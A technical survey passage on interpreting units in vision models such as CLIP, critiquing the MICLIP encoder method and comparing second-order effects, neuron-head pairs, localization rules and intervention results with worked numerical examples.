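With 128 texts for each neuron, accuracy was close to the original model's. The strongest words for one neuron were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For another they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images where it had the largest effects included both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues regard such neurons as polysemantic.

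The word lists alone are weak evidence for this, because an algorithm set to find 128 texts will return 128 for any direction, and some of those texts may only correct the errors of others. Cars and yachts could also share a theme, such as expensive vehicles. The images are better evidence, as is a test of whether the unexpected words can cause CLIP to make mistakes.

### Testing the words with adversarial images

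Gandelsman and colleagues tried to make CLIP mistake one class for another, such as a ship for a truck. They subtracted the text embedding of "ship" from that of "truck" and picked the 100 neurons whose directions best matched the difference. They searched these neurons' word sets for the 25 words that contributed most towards "truck", leaving out synonyms. A language model wrote image descriptions that combined these words with a ship, and an image generator produced 100 pictures from them. The researchers removed any picture that showed a truck or lacked a ship.

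The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, for this method and three baselines. The first baseline used random neurons, the second used total effects, and the third used the words whose embeddings were closest to the difference between the two classes.

| Pictures of | Mistaken for | Random neurons | Total effects | Closest words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
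| Horse | Automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog | Deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird | Frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship | Truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship | Automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The comparison with the closest words is the most informative, because those words should have worked as well if the neurons' directions only repeated what CLIP's text embeddings already show. They did worse in every case, although for birds and frogs the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. Most of the pictures still failed to fool CLIP. Each attack also combines 100 neurons, so the test doesn't confirm the word set of any particular neuron.

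### Pairs of neurons and attention heads

Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet as the image encoder. Its output isn't a simple sum over layers, but its last step is an attention layer that combines the final neurons' activations across the image. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split the output into one contribution for each pair of a neuron $n$ and a head $h$ in this layer:

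$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big[\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_i^n(I)\Big]\,W^{n,h}.$$

Here $z_i^n(I)$ is the neuron's value at position $i$, and $W^{n,h}$ is a fixed row of the head's weights. Bu and Gandelsman report that replacing each neuron-head pair's contribution with a single direction left accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. This follows from the formula, since a pair's contribution is always a multiple of the same vector. For whole neurons, accuracy fell to 66.9% with one direction each and was 70.0% with four. In this model, a neuron's effect depends noticeably on which heads pass it on, so a single position in the shared space describes a neuron less well than it describes a pair.

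Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs held accuracy within about 5% of the original. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 percentage points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. But each neuron is paired with 48 heads, so 10% of the pairs is almost five times the total number of neurons.

Bu and Gandelsman also found that a pair can represent a narrower concept than its neuron. One neuron has its largest effects on images of butterflies, while its pair with head 21 has its largest effects on images of clothing with butterflies on it. The pair's word set contains "butterfly" but nothing about clothing, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". In the formula, the pair's direction is fixed and the images determine only the size of the bracket, so "clothing" may describe when the pair contributes and "butterfly" what it contributes. Some pairs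 still respond to unrelated concepts.

To segment images, or mark the pixels that belong to each object, Bu and Gandelsman combined the 20,000 pairs closest to each class name. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions with the same ratio as in *Network Dissection*. The pairs scored 26.2%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method they tested on this ResNet. Maps from the heads alone scored 24.7% and maps from the neurons alone 16.5%, so most of the performance came from the heads. The best method for transformer versions of CLIP scored 40.1%.

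### Carrying the idea to other vision transformers

Most vision models don't produce outputs in the shared space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, dealt with this by learning maps into it for five other transformers, including DeiT, an ImageNet classifier, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. Their first algorithm works backwards through a model's computation and splits the final vector into contributions $c_i$ from attention heads and MLPs. The second gives each contribution its own linear map $f_i$ and trains the maps to minimize

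$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i^{\top} f_i - I\big\|_F,$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's embedding of the same image, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's embedding. The second keeps each map close to a rotation, so that it doesn't enlarge some features of a contribution and shrink others.

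DeiT's classifier has a vector for each ImageNet class in DeiT's own space, which makes it possible to check the mapping. Balasubramanian and colleagues used these vectors to choose ten class names that described each component, then repeated the procedure after mapping the components into CLIP's space. The names matched 18.5% of the time, compared with 1% expected by chance and 8% when one map was used for every component. Most of the names therefore changed, although exact matching counts a closely related class as a miss. The first term of the loss constrains only the sum, so errors in individual maps can cancel out, and a component's position may be wrong even when the total is right.

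The maps were good enough for some practical uses. Balasubramanian and colleagues used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which can lead a classifier to rely on the background. For each model, they chose ten components associated with location but not with birds, and replaced their contributions with averages. DINO's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 80.0% to 91.1%.

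The method requires training and has two other main limitations. It places whole heads and MLPs rather than neurons, and it includes only their direct effects, which in CLIP reveal little about neurons. Because the training target is CLIP's embeddings, some of the arrangement of the mapped components comes from CLIP.

### What a fixed direction leaves out

The direction of a unit's effect doesn't show how strong the effect is. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set the activations of 12,000 SAE features in CLIP to high values one at a time. Only 1,322 had a strong effect concentrated on a few words. Some of the others changed the output very little, and some spread their effect over hundreds or thousands of words, but cosine similarity would still give each of them a definite position.

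The effect of a feature also depends on the image. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, derived how CLIP's score for a text changes when a feature becomes more active. For an output $x$, a text $t$ and a feature that adds to the output along $v$, the change is approximately proportional to

$$\cos(v, t) - \cos(x, t)\,\cos(x, v).$$

If a feature has a cosine of 0.25 with "dog", and an image has cosines of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.90 with the feature, the estimated effect is $0.25 - (0.30 \times 0.90) = -0.02$. Increasing this feature's activation would lower the score for "dog", even though its direction points towards the word. When the researchers switched features off in order of estimated importance, per-image estimates identified the influential features better than the fixed directions did.

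The second-order lens also leaves out a neuron's effects on where later heads attend and on what later neurons do. The Jacobian lens, a newer method used mainly for language models, includes these effects. It averages the derivatives of a model's final state with respect to an earlier one, which captures the effect of small changes along every path (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) used it to compare vision and language models. The activations of CLIP's image encoder and of DINOv2 (a successor to DINO) resembled those of language models. DINOv2 showed no such resemblance in its effects on the output, and CLIP's resemblance there disappeared after removing the part that its text encoder could explain. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar effects, and some of the structure among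 CLIP's output directions may come from its text encoder.

### When the activating images and the output effect disagree

Suppose a neuron in CLIP responds to snow, and its second-order effect pushes the output towards "husky" because many huskies in the training data stood on snow. The neuron would have two quite different embeddings:

| Embedding | Cosine with "snow" | Cosine with "husky" | Question it answers |
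|---|---|---|---|
| Input side: average of the top images | 0.27 | 0.17 | Which images activate the neuron? |
| Output side: second-order direction | 0.04 | 0.22 | Which texts does the output move towards when the neuron is active? |

Both embeddings are correct. On a map of input-side embeddings the neuron would sit among units for weather and landscapes, and on a map of output-side embeddings it would sit among units for dogs. A researcher who searched the first map for the causes of "husky" predictions would miss it. It takes both embeddings to see that CLIP may be using snow as a clue for huskies, which the researcher could test by putting snow behind other dogs. Averaging the two vectors would hide this. (MICLIP brings in information from the output side differently, through the labels that the target model predicts.)

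Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a language-model feature that is active mainly on text about business and finance but makes the model more likely to produce words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Across several models, descriptions based on inputs better predicted what activates a feature, while descriptions based on outputs better predicted its effect on the model's text. Combining the two generally worked best on both tests.

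Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 65,536 SAE features from CLIP on two measures. They first used CLIP-Dissect to label each feature and measure how well the label fitted. Then they forced the feature to be active while LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, described a blank white picture in one word, and measured how well that word matched the label. Of the features, 18.8% scored above average on both measures, 36.3% below average on both, 19.9% above average only on label fit, and 25.0% above average only on the match with LLaVA's word. A low match score doesn't distinguish a feature that has little effect from one that has a strong effect towards a different concept, as the snow neuron does.

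## Placing a unit with a trained encoder

Averaging the images that activate a unit works for any vision model but leaves out the model's output. The second-order lens takes the output into account but works only in CLIP. MICLIP, a method from Shi and colleagues, is meant to use both the input and the output in any vision model. It trains a small encoder to map the model's activations into the shared space, with the input image and the model's prediction as targets, and then passes single units through the same encoder.

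The encoder can be as simple as a single linear layer. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) found that such a layer translates an image's representation in one vision model into its representation in another surprisingly well. Once their representations were translated into CLIP's space, ordinary vision models could classify images by comparing them with class names, sometimes more accurately than CLIP itself. That paper translated the representations of whole images, while MICLIP also translates single units. Most of the doubts about MICLIP concern this extra step.

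### Training the encoder

Each training example consists of an image $x$, the activation vector $a$ that it produces in the chosen layer, and the label $\hat{c}$ that the target model predicts for it. CLIP's image encoder $E_{\text{img}}$ embeds the image and its text encoder $E_{\text{text}}$ embeds the label. Both stay frozen. The only part that learns is the neuron encoder, a matrix $W$ with one column for each neuron. The loss has two terms:

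$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(Wa,\; E_{\text{text}}(\hat{c})\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(Wa,\; E_{\text{img}}(x)\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the symmetric contrastive loss that trained CLIP, so training pushes $Wa$ to lie closer to its own label and image than to the others in the batch. If the target model mistakes a sea lion for an otter, the first term pulls $Wa$ towards the word "otter" and the second pulls it towards CLIP's embedding of the sea lion photograph.

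Shi and colleagues trained encoders for two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and for CLIP's image encoder. Training took about half an hour and made one pass through 100,000 ImageNet images in batches of 1,024, for a total of 98 updates.

The encoder can also be used to diagnose CLIP's mistakes. Shi and colleagues took an image of a sea anemone that CLIP classified as a feather boa and embedded its activations layer by layer. The embeddings were at first closer to "sea anemone", but in a later layer they became closer to "feather boa". This use needs no assumption about single units, because the encoder receives complete activation vectors, as it did in training. But the first loss term trains the encoder to find the predicted label even when that label is wrong, so the layer where the switch occurs is only where a linear map can first detect the mistake.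 The mistake may have arisen earlier in a form that the map can't detect.

### From activation vectors to single units

To embed neuron $i$, Shi and colleagues give the encoder the basis vector $e^{(i)}$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The result is column $i$ of $W$. With two neurons and a two-dimensional space, for example, $W$ might be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

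If two neurons have the embeddings $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$, an image with activations $(2, 1)$ lands at $2(0.9, 0.1) + 1(0.2, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.0)$. For an SAE feature, the encoder $W$ takes the feature's decoder direction $w_j$ as input. The resulting embedding $Ww_j$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$, which are the neurons' embeddings. A unit's relevance to a concept is the cosine between their embeddings.

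Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, also train a linear map into CLIP's space, but they give it a complete activation vector instead of a single unit. To get this vector, they pick the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction, generate an image that activates those neurons strongly, and run it through the classifier. They can also test the chosen units by checking whether the classifier assigns the generated image to the original class. For a vision transformer, it did so for 11% of images generated from neurons and 99% of those generated from SAE features. For ResNet-50, it did so for 92% with neurons and 83% with SAE features. A drawback of the method is that the resulting text describes six units together.

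### The argument from linearity

An encoder that has only ever received vectors with many active neurons may behave unpredictably on a vector with one. Shi and colleagues answer that a linear encoder can't, because it treats every activation vector as a sum of single-neuron contributions:

$$Wa = \sum_i a_i\, W e^{(i)} = \sum_i a_i\, u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of neuron $i$. They then assume that CLIP's embedding of an image is itself a sum $\sum_k \kappa_k v_k$ of vectors for the concepts in it, and write the similarity between the two as

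$$\text{sim}(Wa, x) \propto \sum_{i,k} a_i\, \kappa_k\, \text{sim}(u_i, v_k).$$

From this they conclude that training explicitly optimizes the match between each neuron and each concept.

The first equation is correct if the encoder adds no constant, and it ensures that the columns are the same in training and in analysis. The second equation holds for dot products but not for the cosines that Shi and colleagues use. With cosines, each term must also include the lengths of $u_i$ and $v_k$, so a neuron with a short column barely affects the total, and the loss does little to correct its direction. The conclusion is the weakest part, because errors in the terms can cancel and leave the sum correct.

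### Two neurons that always fire together

Suppose two neurons have the same activation $s$ on every training image. Together they contribute $s(u_1 + u_2)$. Adding any vector $r$ to $u_1$ and subtracting it from $u_2$ gives

$$s(u_1 + r) + s(u_2 - r) = s(u_1 + u_2),$$

so the loss is exactly the same for every choice of $r$. Let "dog" be the direction $(1, 0)$ and "grass" the direction $(0, 1)$, with $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0, 1)$. Choosing $r = (-1, 1)$ swaps the two embeddings, and the grass neuron is now the dog neuron. No amount of training on these images would reveal the error.

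Real neurons rarely have identical activations, but nearly equal activations cause the same problem. If the first neuron's activation is always 2% above $s$ and the second's is 2% below, the correct sum points along $(1.02, 0.98)$ and the swapped one along $(0.98, 1.02)$. The cosine between these is 0.999, so the swap would hardly change the loss. The problem also arises in larger groups, whenever some weighted combination of the neurons' activations stays close to zero across the images.

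The loss alone doesn't determine $r$, so its value depends on the training procedure. The update to a neuron's column depends on the neuron's activations, so two neurons that always fire equally get identical updates, and the difference between their columns keeps its random initial value. In the example, both would learn a direction halfway between "dog" and "grass". Neurons that fire together therefore probably get similar embeddings, even if later layers use them for different things.

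The random start may matter for all the other neurons too. Shi and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so over 98 steps a weight can change by about 0.01. A common initialization for a layer with 768 inputs, the width of ViT-B/16, gives weights a typical size of about 0.02. With that initialization, the random part of each column would still be longer than the learned part. Searching for a concept could still work, because a random vector has a cosine near zero with every concept, but distances between neurons would be less reliable. Shi and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds and mostly got stable averages. Comparing each unit's embedding across runs would be a better check, because an average over a thousand classes can be stable even when individual embeddings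 change.

Experiments on larger components suggest that the ambiguity is serious in practice. Balasubramanian and colleagues also trained their maps for attention heads and MLPs only on a sum. They compared three versions by how many of the class names that described a component before mapping still described it afterwards.

| Mapping | Cosine distance between the sum and CLIP's embedding | Class names that stayed the same |
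|---|---|---|
| One linear map for all components | 0.23 | 8% |
| A separate map for each component | 0.18 | 15.5% |
| Separate maps, each kept close to a rotation | 0.17 | 18.5% |

The last two versions fit the sum almost equally well but preserved different shares of the names, so fit to the sum is a poor guide to the individual parts. MICLIP's encoder is closest to the version in the first row, since it uses one unrestricted map for everything, but its loss is different and its units are much smaller.

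### Neurons that cancel noise

A neuron can get a misleading embedding even when the training images determine that embedding completely. Statisticians call a variable a suppressor if it has no relation to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and someone reading the model's weights might conclude that age affects the disease. In images, lighting or weather can be suppressors.

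*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a two-variable example that applies to neurons with a change of sign. Let $s$ be how strongly an image shows a dog and $d$ its brightness, with the two independent. Neuron 1 has activation $s - d$ and neuron 2 has activation $d$. To recover $s$, the encoder must add the two activations, since $(s - d) + d = s$. If CLIP's embedding contains nothing about brightness, both columns of $W$ then point exactly at "dog", so neuron 2 has a cosine of 1 with "dog" even though it detects only brightness.

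In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of error in image classifiers. They planted known concepts in the training data, such as a timestamp printed on 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs. They then used images with and without each concept to find its true direction in the network, and compared two estimates with it. The first was the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept. The second was the covariance between each neuron's activation and the concept's presence. For a concept that is either present or absent, this amounts to subtracting the average activation vector of images without the concept from that of images with it. The covariance was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets, even though the classifier's weights separated the images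 better.

The same correction would work for MICLIP. Replacing a neuron's column with the covariance between its activation and the encoder's output gives

$$\tilde{u}_i = \text{Cov}(a_i,\, Wa),$$

and in the example this is zero for the brightness neuron, since $d$ and $s$ are independent. But if the encoder does its job and $Wa$ is close to CLIP's embedding of the image, $\tilde{u}_i$ is close to an average of image embeddings weighted by how far the neuron is above or below its usual activation. That is a version of SemanticLens that uses all the images instead of the top 30, and it needs no trained encoder.

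SAE features are less prone to this problem. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction that carries a concept in a layer from the direction that reads it out. A column of $W$ belongs to a readout direction, whereas an SAE's decoder direction is meant to carry the concept. In the example, the direction that carries "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and the one that carries brightness is $(-1, 1)$, because brightness lowers the first neuron and raises the second. The encoder maps the first direction to "dog" and the second to "dog" minus "dog", which is zero. Both results are correct, provided the SAE has found the right directions. In a real network, the second result would be a short leftover vector, not exactly zero, and it would still have a nearest word.

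### Negative activations and the added bias

Shi and colleagues also argue that the size of a unit's activation makes no difference to its position, because a factor $\alpha$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine and cancels. The denominator contains the length of the vector, however, which is never negative, so the sign remains:

$$\cos(\alpha u, c) = \frac{\alpha}{|\alpha|}\cos(u, c).$$

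If a neuron's vector has a cosine of 0.25 with "snow", the neuron contributes a vector with a cosine of −0.25 whenever its activation is negative. ResNets set negative values to zero at the end of each block, but the neurons of a vision transformer are often negative. SemanticLens can give such a neuron two unrelated vectors, while a linear encoder can only give it a vector and its exact opposite. If the neuron is positive for snow and negative for sand, the encoder can generally place at most one of the two accurately.

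This also limits a claim that Shi and colleagues make for MICLIP. They criticize earlier methods for assuming that a larger activation means a stronger presence of the unit's concept, and their project page lists challenging this assumption as the first contribution. MICLIP doesn't rank units by activation, but its training still relies on the assumption, because in a linear encoder a neuron that is twice as active contributes twice as much of the same vector.

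The bias affects only SAE features. The pseudocode for MICLIP doesn't embed the decoder direction alone. It multiplies the direction by the feature's activation $z_j$ and adds the SAE's offset $b$, so that the embedding is

$$u_j = z_j\, W w_j + W b.$$

Using $z_j w_j + b$ makes sense because it is the SAE's reconstruction of an image with only this feature active, so it resembles the training data more than $w_j$ does. But $Wb$ is the same for every feature and pulls them all towards one point. For example, if two features have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and $Wb$ has length 2 and is perpendicular to both, adding $Wb$ raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8.

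The offset can also change which features lie nearest to a concept. Suppose feature A has a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.30 with "dog", while feature B has length 4 and a cosine of 0.20. After adding the same $Wb$, which is at a right angle to "dog" as well, the cosines are 0.13 for A and 0.18 for B, so B now ranks first. The offset also makes the cosine depend on the feature's activation, which would otherwise cancel. A weakly active feature lies close to $Wb$, and an inactive one lies exactly on it. Subtracting $Wb$ before computing cosines would remove these effects.

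### Does the predicted label make the embedding causal?

Shi and colleagues write that using both images and predictions reveals "the causal trajectory of information processing". The predicted label carries information about the output that the image lacks, but mainly when the model is wrong. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classify about 80% of ImageNet test images correctly, and for those images the predicted label names what the image shows.

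Even when the model is wrong, the label only adds a correlation. Suppose one neuron drives the prediction "husky", while another detects snow and has no influence on later layers. Both are active on many images that the model calls huskies, so both can help the encoder predict the label, and their columns can end up pointing towards "husky". Telling them apart requires changing one neuron's activation and observing the output, which MICLIP's training never does. Any causal evidence comes from the interventions that Shi and colleagues carry out afterwards on units they have already selected, including some with encoders trained on only one of the two loss terms.

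In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also learn a linear map (plus a constant) between a vision model and CLIP, but they use it only to locate concepts in the model's representation of an image. To find out which concepts matter, they erase concepts from the representation and check whether the prediction changes. They look for the smallest sets whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts are erased. For some images of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing one concept can alter the strength of others, and the results concern concepts in a whole representation instead of individual units. Still, a concept that merely accompanies the prediction should fail this test, though it can pass MICLIP's training.

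### How accurate are the descriptions?

Shi and colleagues tested MICLIP's descriptions on the output neurons of the two ImageNet classifiers, as Oikarinen and Weng had done in a similar test of CLIP-Dissect. With the 1,000 class names as candidate labels, MICLIP labelled every neuron correctly in both networks. CLIP-Dissect labelled 95.6% correctly in ResNet-50 and 95.0% in ViT-B/16. A simple baseline that used each neuron's average activation for each class labelled 99.4% correctly in both, only six fewer neurons per network than MICLIP. This baseline relies on the link between activation and concept that Shi and colleagues criticize.

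They also replaced the class names with lists of the 3,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most common English words. Many classes have no exact match in these lists, so they scored each chosen word by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the class name, using either CLIP's text encoder or Mpnet, a separate language model for comparing texts.

| Word list | Method | ResNet-50: CLIP | ResNet-50: Mpnet | ViT-B/16: CLIP | ViT-B/16: Mpnet |
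|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.746 | 0.416 | 0.718 | 0.272 |
| 3,000 | MICLIP | 0.762 | 0.433 | 0.762 | 0.431 |
| 10,000 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.766 | 0.470 | 0.734 | 0.364 |
| 10,000 | MICLIP | 0.789 | 0.503 | 0.779 | 0.475 |
| 20,000 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.790 | 0.526 | 0.756 | 0.438 |
| 20,000 | MICLIP | 0.815 | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.578 |

MICLIP scored higher in every comparison, with a larger margin in the vision transformer. The Mpnet scores are stronger evidence than the CLIP scores, because MICLIP was trained with the same CLIP text encoder that produces the CLIP scores. The results also show that the trained encoder can find suitable words that were not among its training labels.

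The final layer is the easiest one for MICLIP. The predicted label there is the class of the most active neuron, so whenever the "sea lion" neuron has the highest activation, the first loss term pulls the embedding towards the words "sea lion". Training on this layer therefore nearly gives MICLIP the labels it is tested on. In the middle of a network, no label belongs to a particular neuron, several neurons may share a concept, and what activates a neuron can differ from what the neuron affects, as with snow and huskies. A comparable test there would need units whose function researchers know independently, for example because they planted the concept, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps.

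## Localized units: choosing the units that belong to a concept

Shi and colleagues tested MICLIP on units in the middle of a network by intervention, which means changing a unit's activation and measuring the effect on the model's output. They first had to choose which units to change for each concept, a step they call localization. They also used localization to choose the features they plotted as clusters.

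To localize a concept, a researcher ranks all the units in a layer by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the concept embedding, then keeps the top few. If $u_i$ is the embedding of unit $i$, $c$ is the concept embedding and $\tau$ is the number of units to keep, the localized units are

$$L_c = \underset{i}{\text{Top-}\tau}\;\cos(u_i, c).$$

Shi and colleagues used $\tau = 5$ in their interventions. A unit can belong to several concepts, and in a small layer some overlap is unavoidable. A ViT-B/16 layer has 768 neurons. Choosing five for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes makes 5,000 assignments, so the average neuron belongs to six or seven classes.

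Localization here means finding the units in the network that belong to a concept. Bu and Gandelsman attempted a different task, segmentation, in which they used pairs of neurons and heads to locate objects in the image.

### Functional localizers

Neuroscientists use the related term "functional localizer" for a brain-imaging test that finds the areas that respond more to one category, such as faces, than to control images. The test selects areas by their measured response, so it needs neither text nor a shared space.

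Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, applied such a test to three networks: an ordinary ResNet-50, a copy they trained further to predict an embedding of each image's caption, and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They showed each network 72 images each of faces, bodies, places, words and scrambled pictures. A neuron counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other kind of image, with $p < 0.05$ in each comparison. A neuron whose responses don't depend on category would pass all these comparisons by luck well under 1% of the time. Lu and Wang then measured the selected neurons on a second set of images, because testing neurons on the same faces used to select them would overstate their selectivity.

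In the last convolutional block, the copy with language training had several times as many selective neurons:

| Preferred category | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with language training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |
| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |

These neurons were less selective, however. Lu and Wang measured selectivity as

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{preferred}} + R_{\text{other}}},$$

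where $R$ is a neuron's average response. A neuron that averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else scores 50%. Scores were lower after language training, particularly in later layers, and CLIP showed the same pattern of more numerous but less selective neurons. Lu and Wang attribute this to language. The extra training may account for part of the difference, though, since the ordinary ResNet-50 didn't get any, and CLIP also learned from different images.

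Lu and Wang didn't remove any of the selected neurons, so their results don't show whether the networks rely on them. Studies of other models give mixed evidence on this. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged the units of a model for images, sound and text on a flat sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike. A localizer for faces picked out 339 units, which still preferred faces on held-out data. Their responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the face area in the human brain. Driving or suppressing the clusters found this way selectively biased or impaired the model's perception.

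Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got a negative result with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They looked for units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Setting the top 1% of units to zero did not lower accuracy significantly more than setting random units to zero. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units lowered accuracy the most. Removing the units selected for arithmetic also hurt accuracy on the questions about beliefs more than removing the units selected for beliefs. Without these comparisons, any drop in accuracy would have looked like evidence that the localizer worked. The localizer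 for beliefs used only ten stories of each kind, so better stimuli might have found better units.

### A rule that always returns five units

A top-five rule always selects the five units closest to a concept, even if none of them is close. A network trained only on chest X-rays would still have five localized units for "zebra". Under Lu and Wang's test, a network can have no face-selective neurons.

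To judge whether the selected units match a concept, one has to compare their cosines with those chance would produce. If the unit embeddings were random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the five closest to any given concept would typically have cosines between 0.11 and 0.14 in a set of 768 units. In a set of 50,000, about the size of a large SAE, the range would be 0.17 to 0.19. The larger set would look better matched to the concept only because it contains more directions.

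A threshold, such as the minimum overlap in *Network Dissection*, makes it possible to return no units. When *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* applied this minimum to 512 learned directions in a ResNet18, 407 passed. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the number of candidates. In the random example, a threshold of 0.15 would usually exclude all 768 vectors but admit about 17 of the 50,000.

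A null comparison deals with this by running the same analysis on units that can't have learned the concept. A researcher could shuffle the images that go with each activation vector, retrain the encoder, and record the highest cosines. Real units would then be selected only if their cosines exceeded those values. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses a statistical test for the same purpose in models of tabular data. It calculates how likely an association as strong as the observed one would be if no neuron favoured any concept, and corrects for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 38 of 768 neurons with no real association to a concept would have $p < 0.05$ by chance. Requiring $p < 0.05/768$, or about 0.000065, keeps the chance of even one false selection at 5% or less.

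Shi and colleagues select units without using a threshold or a null comparison. Their evidence that these units belong to the concept comes from the interventions.

### Doubling and removing the selected units

For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues took the top five neurons or SAE features and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. If the units carry the concept, doubling their activations should help the model recognize the class, and zeroing them should make recognition worse. The experiments used the tenth layer of ViT-B/16 (80.3% original accuracy) and of CLIP (61.1%), and the last stage of ResNet-50 (80.1%).

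They compared MICLIP with four other ways of choosing five units. The simplest picks the units with the highest average activation on images of the class. The second ranks units by their *Network Dissection* score for the class, using a segmentation model to draw the object outlines it needs, and the third ranks them by their CLIP-Dissect score. The fourth, V-Interp, has a large multimodal model describe the image patches that activate each unit most, then uses CLIP's text encoder to pick the units whose descriptions are closest to the class name. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

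| Units | Chosen by | ResNet-50: doubled | ResNet-50: removed | ViT-B/16: doubled | ViT-B/16: removed | CLIP: doubled | CLIP: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Average activation | 2.27 | −8.98 | −0.19 | −1.43 | −8.05 | −23.30 |
| Neurons | Network Dissection | 0.78 | −2.95 | 0.35 | −0.37 | 0.23 | −0.88 |
| Neurons | CLIP-Dissect | 3.05 | −12.31 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −1.16 |
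| Neurons | V-Interp | 1.71 | −8.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Neurons | MICLIP | 5.32 | −17.24 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 1.10 | −1.50 |
| SAE features | Average activation | 4.34 | −11.98 | 3.68 | −22.77 | 0.43 | −15.94 |
| SAE features | Network Dissection | 0.02 | −0.08 | 1.12 | −4.03 | 0.50 | −1.99 |
| SAE features | CLIP-Dissect | 2.27 | −7.30 | 5.04 | −27.78 | 4.85 | −11.05 |
| SAE features | V-Interp | 0.91 | −2.88 | 1.90 | −7.55 | 1.33 | −2.83 |
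| SAE features | MICLIP | 3.89 | −10.99 | 5.57 | −32.04 | 5.88 | −17.70 |

MICLIP did best with SAE features in the two transformers. Removing five features chosen by MICLIP lowered ViT-B/16's score by 32.0 points and CLIP's by 17.7, compared with 27.8 and 11.1 for CLIP-Dissect. MICLIP was also clearly ahead with neurons in ResNet-50. For SAE features in ResNet-50, however, ranking by average activation worked slightly better in both directions, which does not fit well with Shi and colleagues' argument that activation is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

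No method had much effect on neurons in ViT-B/16, so MICLIP's embeddings are probably not the problem there. With so few neurons for so many classes, the information about a class may be spread over far more than five neurons. Joseph and colleagues found something similar in a late layer of CLIP, where about the same share of neurons and SAE features could steer the output, but there were far more features. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features, the neurons could steer the output toward about 50 of 5,000 words, and the features toward about 550.

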